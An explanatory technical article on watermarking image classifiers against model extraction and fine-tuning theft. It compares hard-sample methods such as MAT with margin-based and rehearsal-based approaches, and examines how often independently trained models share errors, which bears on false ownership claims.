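# Hard-sample watermarks for neural networks, and how to tell a stolen model from one trained independently

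## What does it take to show that a model was stolen?

A watermark for a neural network is a behaviour that the developer trains into the model so they can recognise copies of it later. The behaviour is usually a set of odd answers to secret inputs. The developer tests a suspicious model on those inputs, and if it gives the same odd answers, that is evidence of copying. A hard-sample watermark uses inputs that are difficult to classify, such as a photograph of a horse with the colouring of a dog. Copies tend to keep odd answers of this kind. But an independently trained model can also give the same wrong answers to difficult inputs, which could lead the developer to mistake it for a copy.

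Developers want such evidence because theft is hard to prevent. Boenisch (2020) points out in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* that a model must reveal something to its users to be useful, and a thief can exploit what it reveals. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract reasoning from the company's models, and Ruberry (2026) named Moonshot as the accused in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American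 models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), while acknowledging that distillation is also a legitimate technique.

Query records can show that somebody sent millions of queries, but finding out whether a particular model was trained on the answers requires testing that model.

### What there is to steal, and how

Most research on such tests uses image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, has ten labels, among them dog, horse and automobile. For each label the network computes a score, called a logit, and the label with the highest score is the answer. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

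$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

If a photograph gets a logit of 3.0 for "horse", 2.5 for "dog" and far lower scores for the other labels, the classifier gives "horse" a probability of about 62% and "dog" most of the rest, so it predicts "horse". The logits depend on the network's weights. Training adjusts these numbers to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels on a collection of images, called the training set.

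A thief may get hold of the weights themselves. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes a customer who obtains a model legally and then resells access to it in breach of the licence. Such a thief will often alter the copy slightly, by fine-tuning it (training it further, usually on other data) or pruning it (deleting weights or neurons that contribute little). Either change can damage a watermark while leaving the copy about as accurate as before.

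The other route, model extraction, needs no access to the weights. The thief collects unlabelled images, sends them to the owner's service, records the answers and trains a fresh network to reproduce them. In soft-label extraction, the service returns all the probabilities, so the thief learns that the model nearly classified the horse above as a dog. In hard-label extraction, the service returns only the word "horse". Either way, the copy can be nearly as accurate as the original. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (Li, Maharana and Guo, 2024), a source model (the owner's original) classified 87.9% of ordinary test images correctly, its soft-label copy 88.5% and its hard-label copy 85.4%.

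An extracted copy starts from random weights, so comparing its weights with the owner's would show little. The owner has to compare the models' behaviour instead. Correct answers are almost useless as evidence because every competent classifier gives them. Shared mistakes are more promising because, as Boenisch notes, a faithful extraction reproduces the original's errors as well as its correct answers.

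### Seventy-four out of a hundred

Suppose an owner has 100 secret images, each with an unusual label, and has trained the source model to give those labels. The images and their labels form a trigger set. A rival then launches a similar service. The owner sends it the 100 images, and it returns the expected label for 74 of them, a match rate of 74%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe the resulting dispute as involving an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser presents the trigger set and claims that the suspect's model derives from the accuser's own. The judge runs both models on the images and accepts the claim if the match rate exceeds a threshold. The judge needs only ordinary query access to the suspect's model, and the suspect need not know about the test.

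The owner in this example used a watermark, since the unusual answers came from training. A fingerprint works without any special training: the owner searches the finished model for peculiar answers that it already gives and records them. That spares the model any loss of accuracy, and the judge's procedure stays the same. (The vocabulary is not settled. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprint" for a mark that identifies which customer received a copy.)

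The judge can go wrong by clearing a thief or by condemning an innocent developer. Boenisch calls a test reliable if it misses few thefts, and says it has integrity if it raises few false alarms. A test that declared every model stolen would be perfectly reliable but useless. Raising the threshold for calling a model stolen protects innocent developers but lets more thieves through. False alarms deserve particular attention because, according to Lederer and colleagues, the burden of proof generally lies with the holder of the rights. Research has put more effort into catching thieves, with mixed results. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of removal attacks against eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers and found that no scheme withstood them all.

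Whether 74 matches are evidence of theft depends on how many an independent model would produce. An independent model is one that someone trained for the same task without using the source model, though it may well have learned from the same public photographs. If such a model matched only by luck, with a one in ten chance on each image, the probability of 74 or more matches would be below one in $10^{51}$. If it had a 70% chance on each image, the probability would be more than one in five, and the same 74 matches would give the owner no case.

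Researchers who compare tests usually build a collection of known copies and known independent models and measure how well each test's scores separate them. A common summary is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent model. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three copies have match rates of 74, 60 and 41%, and three independent models have 45, 20 and 12%. The copy scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, one older fingerprinting method had an AUC of 1.00 against fine-tuned copies but 0.81 against extracted ones, which means an independent model looked more like a copy than an extracted copy did in about one pair in five.

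The AUC is useful for ranking methods, but a judge must decide from a single score whether a suspect model was stolen, and the AUC does not give a threshold for that decision.

### Abstract pictures with random labels

Early watermarks for neural networks were stored in the weights, so an owner could check a suspect model only by obtaining its weights. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed a watermark that can be checked through queries alone. Large networks have more weights than their task requires, so whoever controls the training can make a network memorise wrong answers to chosen inputs without disturbing its other answers. Security researchers call this known weakness a backdoor, and Adi and colleagues used it as the owner's watermark.

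Their trigger set consisted of 100 abstract images with randomly chosen labels, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They added two of these images to every training batch. The marked CIFAR-10 model classified 93.8% of ordinary test images correctly, against 93.4% for an unmarked one, so the watermark did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On the trigger set, the marked model gave all 100 expected labels and the unmarked model gave 7. Unmarked models matched 1% of the trigger labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and none on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

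Those low figures are roughly what chance predicts, and the security argument depends on them. An abstract picture has no correct label, so the proof in the paper assumes that an unmarked model assigns one at random. Under that assumption, an innocent developer's model is very unlikely to match enough labels in a long trigger set to be mistaken for a stolen one. Adi and colleagues also had the owner make a cryptographic commitment before any dispute. It works like a sealed envelope, in that the owner cannot change the contents afterwards and nobody else can read them until the owner opens it for the judge.

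The watermark largely survived when the thief had the weights. Models trained on the triggers from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy through four kinds of fine-tuning. After retraining on a different photograph collection, the CIFAR-10 model still gave the expected label for 72% of the triggers, although the test had to use the original output layer, which Adi and colleagues had saved.

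*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) still uses the recipe of synthetic inputs and random labels, adapting it to a different family of classifiers. *DeepTracer* (2025), which builds its triggers by combining pieces of several images, still assumes that the chance of an accidental trigger is one in *K* for a task with *K* classes.

Watermarks made with random labels fail under extraction. The thief queries the source model with ordinary photographs, and the answers don't reveal that the model labels a certain swirl an automobile. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network learns the watermark separately from its real task, which makes the watermark both easy to add and easy to lose. Li and colleagues marked a CIFAR-10 model with 100 randomly chosen photographs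 under random wrong labels and then extracted it. The soft-label copy gave none of the expected answers and the hard-label copy gave 4. With hard samples instead of random ones, and some extra training to strengthen the mark, the soft-label copy gave 74, the figure in the example above, and the hard-label copy gave 56.

### Hard samples and ambiguous evidence

A hard sample is an input that a normally trained model gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. The logit margin measures this as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label. If a model shown a horse gives "horse" a logit of 3.0 and its highest-scoring wrong label, "dog", a logit of 2.5, the margin is −0.5. This is close to zero, so a slightly different network might well have answered "dog". A positive margin means the model got the input wrong.

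When a trigger set contains hard images, we can't assume that an innocent model matches only by luck. The result may be ownership ambiguity, a test outcome that fits both theft and an innocent explanation, or fits two rival owners. This can happen without any wrongdoing, for example when two developers train on the same photographs and both networks misclassify the same horse. Guan and colleagues worried about a related problem, the "common knowledge" that makes most models for a task agree on ordinary images. They therefore built a "hard sample dataset" from images that the source model and several deliberately extracted copies all got wrong. They also suggested keeping only the images that independent models get right, which is a sensible precaution if innocent models share some of the errors. Finding out how many they share requires reference models, which are independent models that someone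 trains to see how innocent ones behave in the test.

A thief can also dispute ownership by forging a watermark. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) showed how to find a second watermark in a model that already carries the owner's. Without changing the weights, the thief picks some images, assigns them random labels, and adjusts faint noise on each image until the model gives the assigned label. This took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the original training time, and the model then scored 100% on both the real and the forged trigger sets. The two parties agree that they hold the same model but disagree about whose it was. Liu and colleagues observe that dates can settle the dispute, because the thief cannot forge a mark before getting the model, so the true owner's timestamped commitment will be older.

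Registration dates don't protect against an accuser who chooses the trigger set in bad faith. In what Liu and colleagues call a false claim, the accuser prepares images that will mislead almost any model for the task, registers them early, and later accuses an innocent model owner of theft.

Honest owners face a dilemma when they choose the labels, because the better a label suits its image, the more easily a stolen copy inherits it, but also the more likely an independently trained model is to give it. *MEA-Defender* (2024) argues that a watermark must resemble the ordinary data of the task to survive extraction, since a thief's queries resemble that data. Jia and colleagues add the requirement that the label be one an unmarked model would be unlikely to give. Labelling a dog-coloured horse "dog" meets the first requirement well but may fail the second. The thief's network learns from the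 source model's answers about real dogs that this colouring means "dog", and applies this to the horse. Another developer's network can learn the same thing from the dogs in its own training set.

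## How is a watermark built from hard samples, and why would a copy inherit it?

MAT, the method behind the 74 matches, is based on images that show features of more than one class, which Li and colleagues call multi-view data. Such images are common. One example is the horse with a dog's colouring, which a network can classify by shape or by colour. MAT picks the training images on which the classes compete most closely, relabels each as the rival class, and trains the source model to predict that label.

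### Choosing, relabelling and retraining

The owner first trains an ordinary, unmarked model on the whole training set. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, let $M^k(x)$ be the logit that this model computes for class $k$. In symbols, the logit margin is

$$LM(x) = \max_{j \neq y} M^j(x) - M^y(x)$$

The owner computes the margin of every training image and keeps the 100 images with the largest margins. The unmarked model has by now passed through the training set 200 times, with the correct labels attached, and these are the images that it still gets wrong or gets right most narrowly. Each of them receives a new label, namely the wrong class with the highest logit:

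$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \neq y} M^j(x)$$

The horse with a margin of −0.5 in the earlier example would be relabeled "dog". If the margin is positive, the new label is the one the unmarked model already gives.

The owner then moves the 100 images out of the ordinary training data $D_c$ and into the trigger set $D_t$, and trains the source model on both by minimising

$$\ell(\theta; D_c) + \ell(\theta; D_t) + \frac{\alpha}{|D_t|} \sum_{(x, \hat{y}) \in D_t} \lVert f(x) - \bar{f}_{\hat{y}} \rVert_2$$

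$\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first two terms penalise wrong answers on ordinary images and unexpected answers on triggers. The third term penalises the distance between $f(x)$ and $\bar{f}_{\hat{y}}$. Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers (the features) from which the network computes its logits, and $\bar{f}_{\hat{y}}$ is the average of that list over the images of the new class, taken from the previous pass through the data. This term forces the network to represent the horse much as it represents dogs, when it could otherwise learn the label "dog" by memorising some incidental detail of the photograph. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the third term counts.

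### How the mark reaches a copy

Li and colleagues use a simplified two-class model to explain why a copy inherits the watermark. In this model, every image is a mixture of a dog feature and a horse feature. Their example horse is 0.2 dog and 0.8 horse. The classifier multiplies the dog part by one weight to get the "dog" logit and the horse part by another to get the "horse" logit.

Suppose both weights are 5. The horse gets logits of 1 for "dog" and 4 for "horse", so the classifier predicts "horse". To change the prediction without changing the horse weight, training has to raise the dog weight above 20. At 25, the logits are 5 and 4, and the prediction is "dog". An ordinary horse with no dog feature has logits of 0 and 5, so the classifier still gets it right.

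The thief never sees the trigger horse, but the marked classifier's outputs on other photographs reveal its heavier dog weight. For an image that is 0.1 dog and 0.9 horse, the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 2%, and the marked one gives it about 12%. A soft-label copy trained on many such outputs ends up with a similarly heavy dog weight, so it also classifies the trigger horse as a dog. Hard labels reveal less, because both classifiers label this image "horse" and differ only on images that are between one-sixth and one-half dog.

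The same arithmetic shows why the trigger images should be hard. If a horse has no dog feature, no dog weight can produce the answer "dog". A real network would have to memorise that photograph, and its answers to other photographs would not reveal this. If the horse's dog feature is 0.45, the dog weight has to rise only from 5 to a little over 6, which affects few other images. But a difference that small could also arise in a model that somebody else trained independently.

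Li and colleagues say the copy learns what the colouring means from the source model's answers about real dogs. But an unmarked model would also answer "dog" to those photographs, so the answers alone cannot carry the mark. The copy has to learn how much the colouring counts when it conflicts with the shape. This means reproducing the source model's decision boundary, the line in the space of images where the answer changes from one class to another.

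One experiment supports the boundary explanation. The thief queried a CIFAR-10 model with SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers that contains no animals. The copy still gave the expected label for 67% of the triggers.

### Protecting arbitrary labels with a margin

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues divided the training images equally between the owner and the thief, and MAT reached match rates of 74% (soft-label) and 56% (hard-label). The strongest older method they scored on match rates, from *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), reached 46% and 10%. That method uses ordinary photographs with random wrong labels.

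"Margin" has a different meaning in this method. It is the amount by which someone can alter a trigger image before the model's answer changes. After normal training, a photograph with a random label sits in a tiny pocket of the wrong class, and a copy that reproduces the boundary only roughly will miss the pocket. Kim and colleagues enlarge it. At each training step, they look for the faint noise $\delta$ that most weakens the assigned label $y'$, and train the model to give that label even with the noise added:

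$$L_{\text{wat}} = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{(x, y') \in D_t} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h(x + \delta), y'\big)$$

where $h$ is the model and $\epsilon$ caps the noise, at 5 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A copy can then get the boundary somewhat wrong and still include the trigger. Kim and colleagues checked this by measuring how much noise the triggers tolerated. The soft-label copies had kept about 40% of the source model's margin, and the hard-label copies about a third.

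Kim and colleagues reported match rates much higher than 46% and 10%. In their tests, copies matched 82% of the triggers after soft-label extraction and 51% after hard-label extraction, while unmarked models matched none. However, their thief queried the source model with the owner's training images, whereas Li and colleagues gave the thief different images and used a smaller network. Li and colleagues regard the thief without the owner's data as the realistic case, which seems fair for a private training set but less so for a model trained on public photographs. They did not test MAT under Kim and colleagues' conditions.

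The two methods make different trade-offs to get copies to inherit the watermark. Kim and colleagues found that their method works about equally well with random labels, the most plausible wrong label or the least plausible one, so the owner can choose labels that an independently trained model would hardly ever give. But the method reduces accuracy. Their source model classified 87.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.1% for a model trained on the same kind of triggers without the added noise. MAT doesn't have to change the network as much because it picks labels that the network already rates as fairly plausible.

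### Which ingredients matter

To find out which parts of MAT do the work, Li and colleagues replaced the choice of images and the choice of labels one at a time. These are the match rates of soft-label copies:

| Trigger images | New label | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | Strongest wrong class | 74% | 77% |
| Random | Strongest wrong class | 12% | 56% |
| Easiest | Strongest wrong class | 1% | 9% |
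| Hardest | Random wrong class | 32% | 15% |
| Hardest | Least likely class | 2% | 9% |

On CIFAR-10, hard images transfer badly with implausible labels, and easy images transfer badly even with the best wrong label available. The 32% for random labels is partly luck, since about one in nine of them will be the strongest wrong class.

On CIFAR-100, randomly chosen images did fairly well as long as they had the right kind of label, probably because hard images are far more common there. The source model was only 61% accurate, and with 100 classes, many photographs have a second class that fits almost as well.

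CIFAR-10 seems to have few suitable images. In this experiment, a copy gave the expected answer on 75 of 100 triggers. Doubling the list to 200 added only 13 matches, and the match rate fell to 44%. An owner therefore can't strengthen the evidence much by adding triggers, though Adi and colleagues could with abstract pictures.

The term that pulls the features together can also lower the source model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding it raised the match rate from 52% to 74% for soft-label copies and from 37% to 56% for hard-label copies, but the source model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.9%. On CIFAR-100, the soft-label match rate rose from 62% to 77%, and accuracy fell from 66.0% to 61.2%. On ImageNet, the soft-label match rate was 82% with or without the term, and accuracy was slightly higher with it. Li and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$, and suggest leaving the term out if accuracy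 matters more than proof of ownership.

To decide ownership, the paper uses a t-test to compare the suspect model's answers on the triggers with those of an unmarked model trained on $D_c$. It reports the p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models behaved alike) but not the unmarked model's match rate. That rate can't have been close to zero, because 37 matches out of 100 would then have given a p-value far below the reported value of about 0.1.

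### Where the copies lose the mark

MAT's match rates after hard-label extraction were low outside CIFAR-10, at 9% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet. The copies were also inaccurate, classifying about 15% of CIFAR-100 test images and 6% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 61% and 76% for the source models. A thief would have little use for such a copy, so failing to recognise it matters little.

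But hard-label extraction can work on CIFAR-100. In Kim and colleagues' tests, where the thief had the owner's training images, hard-label copies were 71% accurate and matched 40% of the triggers. How MAT would perform against a hard-label copy that accurate is unknown.

The watermark survived changes of network architecture reasonably well. When the source model was a ResNet-18 and the copy used VGG11, an older design, the copy matched 62% of the triggers. When both were vision transformers, a newer type of network, the match rates on CIFAR-10 were 58% (soft-label) and 47% (hard-label). The source model in that test was 97.6% accurate, so the method can also work on highly accurate classifiers.

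Li and colleagues also tested the case where the thief has the model's weights. After fine-tuning, or pruning followed by fine-tuning, MAT kept a clearly higher match rate than the margin-based method. An owner may be able to recover some of the watermark that fine-tuning removes. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* that, for watermarks made from trigger sets, retraining a fine-tuned model on the owner's original training images can restore the expected answers, even without including the triggers. For some kinds of trigger, the match rate returned to as much as 100%. This works only if fine-tuning has not changed the weights too much and the owner or a neutral party can retrain the suspect model, which ordinary query access does not allow.

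### One label for two purposes

In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a general reason why marks of this kind reduce accuracy. A classifier that returns one of $C$ labels can convey at most $\log C$ of information with each answer, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. If the answer also has to carry the owner's mark, less of that capacity is left for identifying what the picture shows.

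Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the true class and $Y_w$ the label that the owner assigned. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

The left side is the information the answer gives about the mark to someone who already knows the true class. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer given the true class, which is at most the right side. If ten classes are equally common and the model always identifies them correctly, the last term equals $\log C$, so the answer cannot carry any additional information about the mark.

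The inequality applies only to the trigger images, where it means that a model can't label the same picture both "horse" and "dog". A model can mislabel 100 secret pictures without becoming less accurate on others. Its accuracy falls if it generalises the triggers' labels to similar pictures, but without that generalisation a copy has nothing to learn the watermark from.

Hu and colleagues tested two ways of mislabeling 250 rotated CIFAR-10 images from a single class. When they gave all the images the same wrong label, the source model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%, and a distilled copy gave the expected answer 47% of the time. When they gave each image its own random label, accuracy fell only to 91.6%, but the copy gave the expected answer just 13% of the time, not much more than the 9% for an unmarked model.

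Their argument concerns marks that are unrelated to the true class, and they do not discuss MAT. Hard samples seem to ease the conflict, though this is an inference from their argument. An ordinary model's answer on a hard image carries less information about the true class, so the right side of the inequality is less restrictive. The new label is also related to what the image shows, so the network can produce it by giving more weight to features it already uses.

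In Li and colleagues' ablations, easy triggers lowered the source model's accuracy more than hard ones did and barely carried over to its copy, which fits this reading. With the easiest CIFAR-10 images as triggers, the source model was 82.7% accurate and its copy matched 1% of them. With the hardest, the source model was 87.9% accurate and its copy matched 74%.

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to read the watermark from the model's probabilities instead of its label. Their method, TOPMark, uses a secret key to divide the classes other than the top answers into two groups. It trains the source model to put more of the remaining probability on one group or the other, depending on the trigger. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. However, the judge can use this test only if the suspect service returns probabilities for at least the top few classes, and a cautious thief could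 withhold them.

### Hard samples that the marked model gets right

The conflict disappears if the expected answer is the correct one. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) used hard samples in this way to protect a dataset. The owner publishes a collection of images and later wants to find out whether somebody trained a model on it without permission. The evidence is that the model gets certain images right that ordinary models get wrong.

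The owner first trains a small network to distort photographs so that ordinary classifiers fail on them, while the content stays the same. The owner then adds faint noise to 10% of the images in the dataset and leaves their labels correct. The owner optimises this noise so that a model trained on the dataset also learns to classify the distorted photographs. To test a suspect model, the owner compares the probability it gives the true class on ordinary photographs and on their distorted versions. A model trained on the protected data gives almost the same probability for both.

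On CIFAR-10, models trained on the protected dataset classified 90% of the distorted photographs correctly, while ordinary models classified 13% correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the figures were 58% and 6%. Training on the protected data lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only about one percentage point. Guo and colleagues stress that the mark is harmless to users because it gives an attacker no secret inputs that make the model err.

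An independently trained model may still match here because it is unusually good at unfamiliar images, whereas with MAT it may match because it makes the same mistakes as the source model. When Guo and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with strong data augmentation (random rotations, colour shifts and similar changes to the training images), its score on the distorted photographs rose from 13% to 30%, still far too low to trigger an accusation. They concede that better training could in principle produce a false alarm, but consider it very unlikely, since the other developer would have to come up with something close to the owner's secret distortion.

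The tests covered fine-tuning and pruning but not extraction, so they do not show whether a copy trained on the marked model's answers would inherit the skill.

### Rehearsing the theft

Newer work casts doubt on whether inheritance requires hard samples at all. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, have the owner practise the theft during training. They begin with a source model that already carries an ordinary watermark and with an unmarked model that plays the stolen copy. The pretend copy takes a training step towards the source model's answers on ordinary images. The owner then checks how badly the pretend copy does on the triggers, and works backwards through that training step to find out how the source model should change so that the next copy does better. With $\theta_T$ for the source model's weights and $\theta_S$ for the pretend copy's, the update is

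$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{WM}}(\theta_S(\theta_T))}{\partial \theta_T} + \alpha \frac{\partial L_{\text{Utility}}}{\partial \theta_T} \right)$$

The first term is the pretend copy's error on the triggers, which depends on the source model because the copy learned from it. The second term is the source model's error on ordinary images. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\mu$ sets the step size.

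On CIFAR-10, the triggers were photographs of trucks, overlaid with a learned pattern typical of trucks, and the expected answer was "frog". Real copies gave that answer for 99.9% of the triggers after soft-label extraction and 97.6% after hard-label extraction, compared with 0.3% for unmarked models. Without the rehearsal, soft-label copies gave it for 3.7%. The watermark lowered the source model's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

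These results considerably weaken the case for hard samples. The copies inherited the label almost perfectly, even though a truck is not easily mistaken for a frog. When Mei and colleagues tried every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest match rate (78%) came from cats labelled "dog", one of the most easily confused pairs and so the sort MAT would favour. The accuracy loss is also far smaller than Hu and colleagues' experiments with unrelated labels would suggest.

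Even with the rehearsal, the hard-label match rate on CIFAR-100 was only 69%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 74% when the copy was a smaller network that also learned from the training images' true labels, which counteract the mark. The method also needs a lot of memory, and Mei and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks.

### Comparing the match rates

Some of the apparent differences between methods come from differences between experiments, as *ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Its triggers are photographs with the finest detail removed, as in JPEG compression, and all carry the same target label. The owner turns 10% of the training images into triggers and also simulates edits such as cropping and blurring during training. Yang and colleagues compared this method with several others, including the margin-based one. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results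 beside those from the other papers, with the soft-label figure first and the hard-label figure second.

| Watermark | Tested by | Accuracy of copies | Match rate of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | Kim and colleagues | 91% / 92% | 82% / 51% |
| Margin-based | Li and colleagues | 87% / 84% | 46% / 10% |
| Margin-based | Yang and colleagues | 60% / 37% | 13% / 12% |
| MAT | Li and colleagues | 89% / 85% | 74% / 56% |
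| T2S | Mei and colleagues | 87% / 82% | 99.9% / 97.6% |
| ComMark | Yang and colleagues | 63% / 46% | 95% / 85% |

In three sets of experiments, the margin-based watermark scored 82%, 46% and 13% after soft-label extraction, the last being close to the 10% expected from guessing. Results also varied for Jia and colleagues' entangled watermarks. Soft-label copies of models carrying them matched 51% of the triggers in Kim and colleagues' tests and 15% in Mei and colleagues'.

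The accuracy column helps explain the spread. Kim and colleagues' copies were accurate classifiers, and a copy that reproduces the source model well has more opportunity to reproduce the watermark. Yang and colleagues' copies were often inaccurate, so the low scores in their comparison are hard to interpret. Some of the high scores are doubtful too. In one of their traffic-sign tests, a copy of a ComMark model matched 100% of the triggers but classified fewer than 5% of ordinary signs correctly. A broken model that gave every image the target label would produce the same result.

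Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting how many copies a judge would catch if the threshold wrongly flagged at most one unmarked model in twenty. They trained 20 models for each setting. On CIFAR-10, the judge would catch 20% of distilled copies with Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, 80% with entangled watermarks and 100% with *MEA-Defender*, which builds its triggers by combining images from two classes. But *MEA-Defender* reduced the source model's accuracy from 94.6% to 76.9%, and on CIFAR-100 a judge using it would catch none of the distilled copies. Mei and colleagues dropped it from their own comparison because they could not reproduce the published match rates with the released code.

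None of these three comparisons, by Hu, Mei and Yang and their colleagues, includes MAT, so the evidence that its copies match 74% and 56% of the triggers comes from Li and colleagues' own experiments. In those experiments, the thief had 25,000 photographs from the same collection as the owner's.

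## Do independently trained models make the same mistakes?

Image classifiers trained separately for the same task mostly fail on the same images. A watermark match also requires them to give the same wrong label, which happens less often. An owner whose trigger set consists of hard images needs both rates to work out how many matches an independently trained model will produce.

### Measuring shared errors

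Two good classifiers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

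$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ made unrelated errors. A kappa of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of the images. If they actually agree in this way on 94%, kappa is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Each model then fails alone on 3% of the images, and both fail on 7%. Since each model errs on 10% of the images, it shares 70% of its errors with the other, compared with 10% by chance.

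More generally, if both models have error rate $e$, each repeats a share $e + \kappa(1 - e)$ of the other's errors. For the same kappa, less accurate models therefore have a larger share of their errors in common.

### Different networks, same failures

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet with each other and with people. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different architecture families and have 121 and 18 layers. Pairs from the same family had higher kappas on average, but pairs from different families also had high ones. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain had a kappa of 0.71. People had a kappa of 0.33 with each other on these pictures, and only 0.07 with the ResNet-50.

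The kappa of 0.793 is a maximum, and it comes from 160 images that a filter had reduced to something like line drawings. If chance agreement is 50%, agreeing on eight more or eight fewer of those images changes kappa by 0.1. For the three kinds of altered image in the study, the average kappa between networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.67.

Ordinary photographs give a similar result with far more data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, or 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas unrelated errors would give 62%. This is a kappa of about 0.6. Given the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, each model in a typical pair misclassified roughly 70% of the images that the other misclassified.

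Less accurate models also misclassify most of the images that more accurate models misclassify. For pairs of the same 66 models, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) counted the images that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. These made up less than 9% of all images for every pair, and less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. Suppose the owner's model misclassifies 20% of all images, and a less accurate competitor correctly classifies 5 percentage points of that 20%. The competitor then misclassifies the remaining 15 points, or three-quarters of the images that the owner's model gets wrong.

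### Changing one thing at a time

These comparisons used models that differed in many ways at once. To see which differences matter, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then retrained it, changing one setting each time, such as the random starting weights, the order of the images, the training algorithm, the learning rate or the architecture. Kappa stayed at around 0.7 whatever they changed. At the networks' average accuracy of 69%, this means that two networks share nearly 80% of their errors.

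They then compared thirteen of these networks. For 48.2% of the 50,000 test images, all thirteen were right, and for 14.3%, all thirteen were wrong. If every image were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, all thirteen would be right on under 1% of the images and all wrong on about one in four million. The images that every network got wrong made up nearly half of a typical network's errors.

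The results were similar for eleven models chosen to be dissimilar, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. About 46% of the images were easy for at least ten of the models, and 11.5% were hard for at least ten. Meding and colleagues also found high consistency on CIFAR-100 and on an artificial dataset of pure noise whose classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied, so the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to photographs.

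When they removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong, kappa fell sharply, often to nearly zero. Some of that fall was inevitable, because discarding the images on which a group of networks agrees lowers the measured agreement within that group. A better test would use one group of networks to choose which images to remove and measure kappa on another group. Even so, the result supports Guan and colleagues' suggestion that an owner should drop images that independent models also get wrong.

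### Training data matters more than architecture

Meding and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, and kappa was still about 0.7. An innocent developer's model can therefore make many of the same mistakes as the owner's, even if it was trained on none of the owner's images.

However, the two halves came from the same collection. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested a larger change of data in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each photograph's texture, and with three other architectures trained on ImageNet itself. The table gives kappa on five kinds of altered image.

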